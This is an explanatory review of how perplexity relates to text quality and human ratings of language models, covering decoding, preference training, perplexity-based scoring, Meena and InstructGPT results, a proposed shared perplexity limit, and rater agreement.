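The decoding method has no effect on perplexity, but it can also determine whether the output is readable. Arora and colleagues compared several decoding methods on the same GPT-2 model, which had a perplexity of 37.5 on the Wikipedia text. When the model always took the most probable token, it got stuck repeating one sentence about a naval blockade, and it scored 0.90 on a measure of repeated four-token sequences. Picking tokens somewhat more randomly than the model's own probabilities would reduced the score to 0.16, compared with 0.03 for human text. A reader would find the repetitive continuations unusable and the more random ones at least varied, though the latter contained plenty of invented history.

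### Training on preferences narrows the wording

The choice of decoding method usually matters less for assistant models because they have fewer plausible tokens to choose from. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this with the branching factor, the exponential of a model's average entropy per token as it writes, which can be read as the effective number of next tokens available. In the Llama models tested, the training that turns a base model into an assistant reduced this number two- to fivefold overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from about 12 to 1.2.

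Suppose people begin their answers to a prompt in 12 different ways, all equally common, and a base model gives each opening a probability of 1/12. Its average log loss on the openings, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, is $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$. After further training, the model uses one opening 97% of the time and divides the other 3% equally among the rest. Its branching factor falls to about 1.2, and its average log loss on the human openings rises to 5.4. The model is now much worse at predicting what people write, but its answers may well have improved, since it could have settled on the clearest opening.

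Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found such a loss in practice. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models and their RLHF-trained versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news published after the models were built. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on all nine, even on conversations with assistants, the text closest to their training. The gap remained after both kinds of model were trained further on each collection, so a quick adjustment does not seem to undo it.

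The RLHF models were far more certain than the base models on their own output, giving the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Their answers to the same prompt also shared passages. Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100. They suggest that these fixed passages help a model plan a long answer, because it can predict where the answer is going. If this hypothesis is right, writing coherently requires some loss of predictive skill.

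Whether training raises or lowers a model's perplexity depends on whose text the evaluator uses. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured a small model's perplexity on its own answers to prompts from a toxicity test. It was 7.10 before further training and 6.32 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Training the fine-tuned model on preferences lowered it further, to 6.25 with one method and 6.15 with another. Most of the drop in this case came before the model was trained on preferences.

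Narrower wording is a drawback for users who want ten different story ideas. Preference ratings can miss this too, because a rater who sees one answer per model cannot tell that the model would give nearly the same answer every time.

### Scoring answers with another model's perplexity

Some researchers also use perplexity to grade text that a model has written. They run the text through a second language model and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. This evaluates the first model's own output, including the effects of decoding, but it replaces a reader's judgment with the second model's predictions.

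Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) gave an early warning in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They ran GPT-2 large on 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, which should have had low perplexity. Passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones had much lower perplexities. Two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 on their own and 61 when joined.

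The team then damaged the passages on purpose. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times cut the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8, because a model that has seen a phrase several times predicts the next copy easily. In a slightly different selection of passages, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. A few extreme passages dominate these averages, so the exact figures mean little. The repetition result is still solid, because after the ten tokens had been repeated three times, no passage had a higher perplexity than its original.

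Good writing can also score badly. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, point out that sound, coherent text gets a high perplexity if its wording is unusual. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used several methods to make models write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, and had a large language model judge the fluency of the results. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. Some of the lowest perplexities went to text that repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, while a graceful sentence comparing a soft rustle to a sock sliding across a drawer had a high perplexity. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with judged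 fluency, probably because repetition was the main fault in these texts.

The practice has nevertheless become standard for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. It is generally impractical to compute the exact probability that such a model gives to a text, so ordinary perplexity is unavailable. Franca and Tong explain what goes wrong when researchers use a second model's perplexity in its place. If $G$ is the distribution of the generated texts and $R$ is now the scoring model, then

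$$\ln \text{GenPPL} = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)\right]$$

The first term, previously a constant, now measures how varied the generator's output is, so a generator can lower its score by writing less varied texts. It gets the best possible score by always producing the single text that the scoring model finds most probable.

Researchers knew about the danger and usually report a second number, the variety of tokens within each text. To test whether that was enough, Franca and Tong built four generators that involve no training and produce nonsense. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again, so its text begins with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to". On web text it did as well as the best trained models:

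| Source of the text | Perplexity under the scoring model | Variety of tokens within a text (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| CoBit-M, a trained diffusion model | 19.3 | 5.39 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| An ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 |

Periodic-400 had the highest variety score of all, though it writes the same text every time. On a second collection, of shorter texts, a version with 64 tokens scored 29.4, far better than the real text at 56.9 (lower is better). Three of the four model judges still ranked all the untrained generators, which produce nonsense, below every trained one.

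Nine people also compared 35-word openings from 12 trained models and from real pages. CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the 12, came ninth in their ratings. But the models with the second- and third-lowest perplexity were their two favorites, and the two with the highest perplexity came last. The ranking is rough because it is based on only 300 comparisons. It suggests that perplexity carries some information about models that produce real sentences, but is not a reliable way to identify models that don't.

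Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) found in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* that a model can have much better perplexity without writing better text. They compared an older diffusion model, MDLM, with DiDi-Instruct, a newer one built to write in fewer steps, using 40 texts from each model in each of eight settings. DiDi-Instruct had lower perplexity every time, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. A language model judging the texts blind rated MDLM's quality higher in seven settings and tied the two in the eighth, where DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 4.6 times lower. MDLM's texts were also more varied in all eight. When the researchers read the outputs, they noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences, which are easy for the scoring model to predict. Forty texts per setting is a small sample, and no human raters were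 involved.

In another experiment by Amin and colleagues, lower perplexity did go with better text. They left MDLM unchanged but made its sampling favor probable tokens a little more. The perplexity of its texts fell from 155 to 41 at 64 steps, and all five model judges rated the quality higher. Yet the same kind of adjustment made the model's predictions of held-out text worse in all 15 cases they measured. A diffusion model chooses several tokens at once without coordinating them, so it may produce a city name like "New Angeles" even if each prediction is reasonable. Favoring the most probable tokens makes such errors rarer but makes the model's predictions of what people write less accurate.

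### What perplexity still does well

Measuring perplexity on held-out text takes only one pass of the model over the text and no raters. A second evaluator who uses the same model, text and settings should get essentially the same number, while a new panel of raters might not produce the same win rate.

Perplexity is also sensitive to changes too small to alter an answer. Suppose training raises a model's probability for the right word from 0.20 to 0.25 while a wrong word stays at 0.40. If the model always picks the most probable token, it makes the same mistake as before and raters see no difference. But the right word's negative log-probability falls from 1.61 to 1.39, which lowers perplexity. Counting wrong guesses would miss the improvement too, and *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, warns that such a count is of little use when every model guesses wrong nearly all the time.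 A test text of a million tokens yields a million of these measurements, whereas each human comparison yields one judgment.

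## When does lower perplexity go with better human ratings?

Lower perplexity tends to go with better human ratings when models differ mainly in how well they learned to predict text and have the same decoding and later training. Google's Meena chatbot is the best-known case in which the two measures improved together. Facebook's work on a rival chatbot and later experiments with assistant models show what can make them diverge.

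### Versions of one chatbot

Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, with minimizing perplexity as the only objective. They then asked whether versions with lower perplexity also conversed better. To measure conversation quality, they designed a human evaluation score called the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA).

SSA averages the percentage of replies that raters mark as sensible and the percentage they mark as specific. A reply that is confusing, illogical or factually wrong isn't sensible, and one that would fit dozens of other conversations isn't specific. Replies that aren't sensible also count as not specific.

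The question about specificity penalizes chatbots that give vague, generic replies. To show this, the researchers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real conversational model. But they found none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. As a result, GenericBot's SSA was 35%, and DialoGPT's was 51%.

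Raters often disagreed about individual replies. Five crowd workers labeled each reply in the fixed set of test conversations, and they agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Some of that agreement is luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it by comparing the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. These figures imply that raters who assigned the same mix of labels at random would have agreed about 59% of the time on sensibleness and 51% on specificity. The real raters agreed more often than that, but not by much.

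Noisy labels matter less when a score averages hundreds of them. In a second test, people had 100 open-ended conversations with each version of Meena, which gave at least 700 labeled replies per version. A percentage near 72% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, or somewhat more because replies in the same conversation are related. That is small enough to tell a good version from a poor one.

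Across the versions of Meena, perplexity explained 93% of the variance in SSA from these free conversations, a correlation of about −0.96. The correlation was also strong in the fixed conversations. The result surprised the researchers because other automatic scores, such as those based on overlap with a reference reply, had correlated poorly with human judgments of chatbots.

The link between perplexity and SSA is less surprising given what SSA measures. In a separate check, Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each reply looked like something a person might say. Across several chatbots and a set of human replies, SSA explained 96% of the variance in those answers. SSA is therefore close to a measure of how human a reply sounds, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts what humans say. Helpfulness would have been a harder test, since a reply can sound human without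 being useful.

The researchers' best version trained on perplexity alone had an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people. Based on the correlation, they suggested that lower perplexity might close the gap. Their full system closed half of it, reaching 79%, by adding a filter for replies and tuning the decoding, a change that does not affect perplexity.

### The same perplexity with different decoding

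Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) built Facebook chatbots with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They reported in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that two models with the same perplexity "can give vastly different results" if they use different decoding methods.

Much of the difference came from reply length. Beam search, a common decoding method, keeps a fixed number of partly written replies, extends each with every possible next token and retains the most probable results. It tends to produce shorter replies than the human ones the model learned from, and raters found very short replies dull. When replies were too long, the bot seemed to waffle and not to listen.

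The simplest remedy for overly short replies was to forbid the token that ends a reply until the reply reached a minimum length. The team also tried a second model that predicted from the conversation which of four length ranges the next reply should fall into, and set the minimum accordingly. Neither remedy changes the chatbot's perplexity on human conversations.

Earlier work, including the Meena paper, reported that beam search was worse than picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. Roller and colleagues found that beam search gave strong results when they chose its settings carefully. A comparison of two models can therefore depend partly on which team spent more time tuning decoding.

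Fine-tuning on conversations meant to display personality, knowledge and empathy also helped, and small models trained this way matched or beat larger ones that weren't. This is weaker evidence about perplexity, because fine-tuning changes a model's predictions as well as its manner. The direct comparison with Meena is also weaker evidence. People found Facebook's best model more engaging 75% of the time and more human 65% of the time, but the two systems differed in size, data and decoding, so the result can't be credited to any one of them.

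The two studies are compatible. Adiwardana and colleagues compared models that differed in how well they predicted conversation, whereas Roller and colleagues showed how much human ratings can change when the model's predictions stay the same.

### More fine-tuning can raise perplexity and ratings together

An assistant model's perplexity can get worse while its human ratings improve, even when the decoding method stays the same. To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers for 16 passes. Validation loss was lowest after the first pass and then rose, which is usually a sign that a model is memorizing its training examples. Yet the further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

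Zhou, Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen example answers. As fine-tuning went on, perplexity on held-out answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, got worse while the quality of the model's own answers improved. ChatGPT measured that quality by grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Its grades may differ from people's, so this result alone is weak evidence about human ratings, but it is more convincing alongside InstructGPT's, which came from human raters.

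Perplexity and human ratings can rise together during training. Suppose the next word in an answer could be either of two good words or a bad one. After one pass over the training data, the model gives the first good word a probability of 0.45, the bad word 0.40 and the second good word 0.15. After several more passes, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the held-out answer uses the second good word, the model's loss on that word rises from 1.90 to 3.00. But a model that samples from these probabilities now writes the bad word 5% of the time instead of 40%, so readers get better answers.

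If the model had become just as certain of the bad word, the rise in perplexity would have correctly signalled a problem. A model can also become worse at both prediction and answering. The two experiments show that rising validation loss is a poor reason to stop fine-tuning an assistant, but they don't show that rising perplexity is good in itself.

### Choosing between two answers

The Meena study compared averages over hundreds of replies. Picking the better of two answers is harder. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of automatic ways to evaluate instruction following, tested whether perplexity could do it by choosing the answer with the lower perplexity in each pair. This method matched human choices 50.3% of the time, about the same as chance, while a human rater matched other people's choices 67.0% of the time.

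People agree with each other on only two pairs in three, so human agreement is a more useful benchmark than 100%, which no automatic method can be expected to approach. Still, perplexity matched human preferences barely more often than the 50% expected by chance, while a person does so 17 percentage points more often than chance.

Perplexity could still rank whole models correctly. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 55% of prompts. A measure that always chose A would put the two models in the right order, but it would match people's preferences on only 55% of the pairs. So HREF's result is strong evidence against using perplexity to judge individual answers, but only weak evidence against using it to compare models. How the models were trained matters much more to whether perplexity can compare them.

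### OpenAI's proposal to compare developers

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed base-model log-perplexity as a measure that developers could share. The argument is that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction should be an early and general sign of progress in everything built on it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone.

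Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure of how capable models are becoming, rather than how much people like their answers. But the argument relies on the same link between predicting text and being useful, and the data cover far stronger models than Meena.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with a break in February 2026. Before the break, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, which is a reduction in perplexity of about 2% a year. Afterward it fell roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year, which is a reduction in perplexity of about 14% a year. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

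The blogger thezvi pointed to the flat part of the chart and wrote that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though almost three years separate them. The post gives no figure for the difference, but the METR researchers' slope allows a rough estimate. At 0.022 a year, log-perplexity would have fallen by about 0.06 over that period, making perplexity about 6% lower. At the 2026 pace, the same fall would take less than five months, so the difference was small by recent standards, though probably not zero.

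The drop in log-perplexity may also have been larger than it looks if the chart doesn't correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a log-perplexity of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.859 per old token. That difference of 0.045 is as large as two years of progress at the earlier rate.

Even so, a difference of a few percent in perplexity is hard to reconcile with how much OpenAI's models improved between 2023 and the end of 2025. thezvi attributes nearly all of that progress to training after pretraining and to the move to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

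Individual models support this reading. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models next to their scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

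GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The same effect is smaller in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, but 12 points below o3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are the fairest pair in the table for testing the effect of pretraining because neither is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored higher. One pair is very little evidence, but it fits the Meena result. However, these scores come from a capability index, not from people choosing between answers, and a model can score higher on such an index without becoming more pleasant or clearer to read.

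### Objections to a shared number

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still correlates with perceived real-world performance. This is an impression rather than a measurement. It fits 2026, when both improved quickly, better than the preceding years, when log-perplexity barely changed.

There are also doubts about the test text, which was OpenAI's own code. The company admits the set is small, as thezvi notes, but this is less of a problem for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, because an unusually easy or difficult file affects all of them. Using code rather than other text could matter more. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so they might improve faster on this test than in general.

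Comparing companies is harder still because, according to oaoage, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Anthropic also warns that a developer could shift its figure by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. This objection is serious because Pachocki's proposal was meant to give developers a common measure, but a shared test text and a conversion to bits per byte would partly address it.

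Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, because developers would still be free to improve their models through reinforcement learning. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Researchers at METR have since offered a partial explanation for why the perplexity of OpenAI's models suddenly began to fall faster while two capability indexes showed no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they propose that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which perplexity doesn't measure. They present this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

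### How much improves at a fixed perplexity

A test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, puts a number on the gains that perplexity misses. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The study measured each base model's log-perplexity on text published after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. It then fitted a simple equation:

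$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The equation explained 90% of the variance in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which summarizes a model's capabilities in one score. That figure is close to Meena's 93%, but the two aren't equivalent, because release date accounts for part of the 90%.

Between two models with equally good base models, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would remain if perplexity stopped improving (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed developers to look for gains elsewhere.

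The study is also relevant to Ord's objection. It measured perplexity on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the main finding was the same whichever was used. Results on individual collections agreed less well, so using a single small set such as OpenAI's is still riskier than using a broad mixture.

### What has to stay the same

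The studies fall into a fairly clear pattern once they are sorted by what differed between the models:

| What differed | Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How well versions of one chatbot predicted conversation | Adiwardana and colleagues | Lower perplexity went with better human scores |
| Decoding | Roller and colleagues | Ratings changed a great deal at the same perplexity |
| Number of passes over example answers | InstructGPT, LIMA | Answers improved as perplexity got worse |
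| Reinforcement learning | GPT-4o and o3 | Capability rose at nearly the same loss |
| Base model and release date | Ivanov | Both helped to predict capability |

Human ratings of an answer reflect pretraining, later training and decoding, while a base model's perplexity reflects only pretraining. When every model has the same later training and decoding, differences in ratings must come mostly from pretraining, so perplexity has a good chance of tracking them. If a developer changes the later training or decoding, ratings can change a lot while the base model's perplexity stays the same.

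Model size seems to matter less than these conditions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. A small model that trains for longer can thus match a larger one, as long as both learn from the same kind of text and use the same tokenizer. The tasks had known answers and didn't involve human ratings, so the results support only the link between better prediction and greater ability, not the link between ability and ratings.

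Whether lower perplexity goes with better ratings also depends on what raters are looking for. Meena's raters wanted replies that made sense and suited the conversation, and a model that predicts conversation badly will fail at both. When all the models write fluent and relevant answers, raters have to choose on other grounds, such as tone, length or whether the answer does what the user asked. These depend less directly on how well a model predicts human text. The Meena correlation could therefore be much weaker among today's assistants, even if a developer kept decoding and later training fixed. Neither the capability indexes nor the open-weight study can show whether it is.

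Perplexity is most useful to developers early, before the models can give answers worth rating. Comparing base models in bits per byte on the same broad text gives a reasonable idea of which one to build on. Once fine-tuning begins, developers need to look at the models' answers. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised models by the reward model's score instead of validation loss, and the LIMA team picked its model by hand, using answers to 50 held-out prompts.

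## How often do raters agree, and does it matter who they are?

In most studies, two people comparing the same pair of answers pick the same one about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Agreement can fall almost to chance when the answers are close in quality and the task is a matter of taste. Using different raters changes many individual verdicts but rarely changes the ranking of a few models whose scores are far apart. It probably would reorder a long list of models with similar scores.

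### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement between two raters, as Krippendorff's alpha did for Meena's groups of five. On both scales, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and each picks both options equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.23/0.5, or 0.46.

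Chance agreement rises when one option is much more popular. Suppose two raters each prefer model A's answer on 85% of prompts. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 73% gives a kappa of about −0.06. Both raters clearly think A is better, and kappa is low only because they differ about which prompts are the exceptions. If the analyst instead records whether each rater chose the left or right answer, and the positions are random, chance agreement is about 50% and the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.46. A kappa for pairwise comparisons is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers explain what they counted.

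Raw agreement rates aren't comparable between studies that allow ties and studies that don't, because a tie option gives raters another way to disagree. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person had no preference, which probably removed some of the hardest cases and raised the agreement rate.

### What disagreement does to a win rate

Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, and each rater independently identifies it 84% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

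$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

An agreement rate of 73% can therefore come from raters who are individually quite accurate.

Now suppose model A truly has the better answer on 70% of prompts. Raters choose A when they judge those prompts correctly and when they misjudge the other 30%:

$$0.70 \times 0.84 + 0.30 \times 0.16 \approx 0.64$$

The raters' mistakes cut A's lead over an even split from 20 points to about 14. More comparisons would narrow the error bars around 64% but not move the figure toward 70%. For raters with accuracy $a$, the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by $2a - 1$, which is 0.68 here. In this simple model, $2a - 1$ is also the square root of kappa, so a researcher who knows kappa can estimate how much the lead has shrunk.

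Having three people judge each pair and taking the majority verdict improves accuracy. If each is right 84% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, and the measured win rate rises to about 67%. The majority should also agree with a fourth person of the same accuracy about 79% of the time, compared with 73% for a single rater. Stiennon and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. On comparisons that several raters had judged, a single rater agreed with OpenAI's researchers 72% of the time, and the most common verdict among three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

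The example relies on strong assumptions. Raters who share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, will agree more often without being more accurate. Pairs also vary in difficulty. If half were obvious and the other half coin tosses, raters would agree 75% of the time, but taking a majority of three would not raise their agreement with anyone. The rise from 72% to 77% suggests that OpenAI's raters and researchers shared some standard that single judgments captured imperfectly. The assumption that one answer is truly better is harder to defend, especially for creative work.

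### Difficulty, training and discussion

Agreement depends heavily on which answers people compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the least skilled raters agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which compared two summaries that the same model wrote with random decoding. The most skilled raters agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest ones, which compared a supervised model's summary with the Reddit poster's own.

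The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. On one set of summaries that both groups judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). That difference could be chance, but it's hard to blame the disagreement on careless contractors when the people who designed the task disagreed as often.

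When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can reveal an error that one person missed, such as a wrong detail in a summary of the post. It can also lead one person to defer to another, so more careful independent judgments might produce a different rate.

These raters were also selected and trained. OpenAI kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with its researchers, gave them feedback, and dismissed the weakest performers. Such selection makes raters more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what an untrained user would choose. But dropping data from raters who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and neither did dropping low-confidence judgments, so even unreliable judgments contained some useful information.

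A group's standards can also drift over a long project. To detect this, the team put comparisons between its supervised model's summaries and the posters' own into most batches and tracked how often raters chose each. The proportion stayed roughly constant.

InstructGPT covered a much wider range of requests, but its raters agreed about as often. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who supplied training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group hired for testing agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group was unscreened, so screening was evidently not necessary for this level of agreement. The gap could reflect which answers each group compared, so it doesn't show that unscreened raters are more consistent. Both figures are higher than the 67.0% in HREF.

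More recent work on conversations found lower agreement, using a stricter measure. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset from Upwork. Professional writers composed whole dialogues, and language models then proposed replacements for individual turns. Five raters judged how closely each replacement matched the writer's turn in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about 25% of items.

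That 25% is less bad than it looks beside OpenAI's figures, because five people all agree much less often than two do. Five raters who were each right 84% of the time on a two-way choice would all agree on only 42% of items, and the UPHELD question about content had five possible answers. The UPHELD raters were also scoring how well replies matched a reference instead of choosing between two models. They agreed most on the random text and paraphrases of the writer's own turn that the team had planted as checks, so they were evidently paying attention.

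Raters may disagree in pairwise comparisons partly because two acceptable replies are hard to rank. In a pilot for UPHELD, people struggled to choose the more reasonable of two reasonable replies, and the final version asked only whether each reply was reasonable, yes or no. As models improve, more comparisons will be between two acceptable replies, so agreement should fall even if raters are just as careful.

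### Asking again, or asking differently

Raters may also disagree with their own earlier scores. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals based on patents. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point.

A one-point change is small, but it could easily reverse a preference between two proposals with similar scores. The evidence is thin, though, because all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth and could come from as few as eight scores. Judging a proposal's market prospects may also be harder than judging a chatbot's answer, and three months is long enough for an expert to learn something that justifies a new score.

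The way the question is put can change the result as well. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score individual answers from 1 to 7. Others chose between the same answers in pairs and could call a tie. The team converted the scores into verdicts, so that a 5 beats a 4, and compared them with the choices on 500 pairs:

| Verdict from the scores | Raters chose A | Raters called a tie | Raters chose B |
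|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Tie | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| B better | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave different verdicts on about 59% of the pairs, usually because one produced a tie and the other a winner. They named opposite winners on 14.2% of the pairs, and when both named a winner, they agreed about 66% of the time. Across the whole table, kappa is only about 0.11.

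One group of 13 raters gave the scores and another 13 made the choices, so these numbers don't show people contradicting themselves. Some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, which Bansal and colleagues measured separately. They compared one person's choice with the verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the scores and choices in the table is about 63%. Changing the method therefore altered the verdicts about as much as changing the person did. The method probably had some effect of its own, since each figure in the table combines three people's judgments, and combined judgments should agree more often than individual ones.

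The raters' explanations also suggest that people focus on different qualities when they compare answers than when they score them separately. In one example, raters who saw both answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers separately penalized the first for being dense and not following the instructions.

Whether raters score answers or choose between them can affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues had an open model write 64 answers to each request and used a reward model to pick the best. One reward model was trained on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its pairwise choices. When human raters made pairwise choices against an older OpenAI model, the open model won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the score-trained one, and 45.1% with the choice-trained one. When human raters gave scores instead, the score-trained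 reward model raised the win rate by about 5 points and the choice-trained one by about 4, so the choice-trained one no longer had an advantage. With 553 requests, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a reason not to compare a win rate based on scores with one based on choices.

### Mistakes or differences of taste

An agreement rate can't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose that on every prompt 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. Two people will then agree 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if every prompt had one right answer and each person missed it 16% of the time.

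If raters disagree because they make mistakes, the 64% in the earlier example understates model A's true 70%, and taking a majority of several raters removes errors. If they disagree because their tastes differ, 64% is the correct share of individual preferences for A, and 70% is the share of prompts on which most people prefer A. Taking a majority then hides the minority's preferences.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers evidence that raters' personal taste can dominate their judgments. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, and the other from a comparable model without reasoning training, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The students chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities, including empathy and authenticity, and could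 not choose a tie.

The students agreed 53.9% of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.070, and only 51.9% of the time on overall preference. They chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of all overall judgments, but individual students varied widely, with one choosing it 80% of the time and another only 36.7%.

Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. If all seven students had the same 55.2% leaning, each person's figure over 60 pairs would have a standard error of about 6.4 points. The highest is nearly four standard errors above the average and the lowest nearly three below it. Careless clicking would move everyone's figure toward 50% rather than in opposite directions.

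The researchers give other reasons to think the students took the task seriously. The students spent a median of about two to seven minutes on each pair. For six of the seven, ratings on at least one of the five qualities closely matched their overall preference, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. Two students' choices depended relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to many qualities. But someone who picked a favorite on a whim and then rated it higher on everything would show the same consistency. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven students agreed. Seven students tossing coins would all agree on about one pair in 60, so this is weak support.

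The sample is small, all seven students came from one university, and forcing a choice may have made indifference look like disagreement. Still, the results show that an average can mislead. A developer who hired only the student at 80% would conclude that the reasoning models write much better stories, while hiring only the student at 36.7% would lead to the opposite conclusion.

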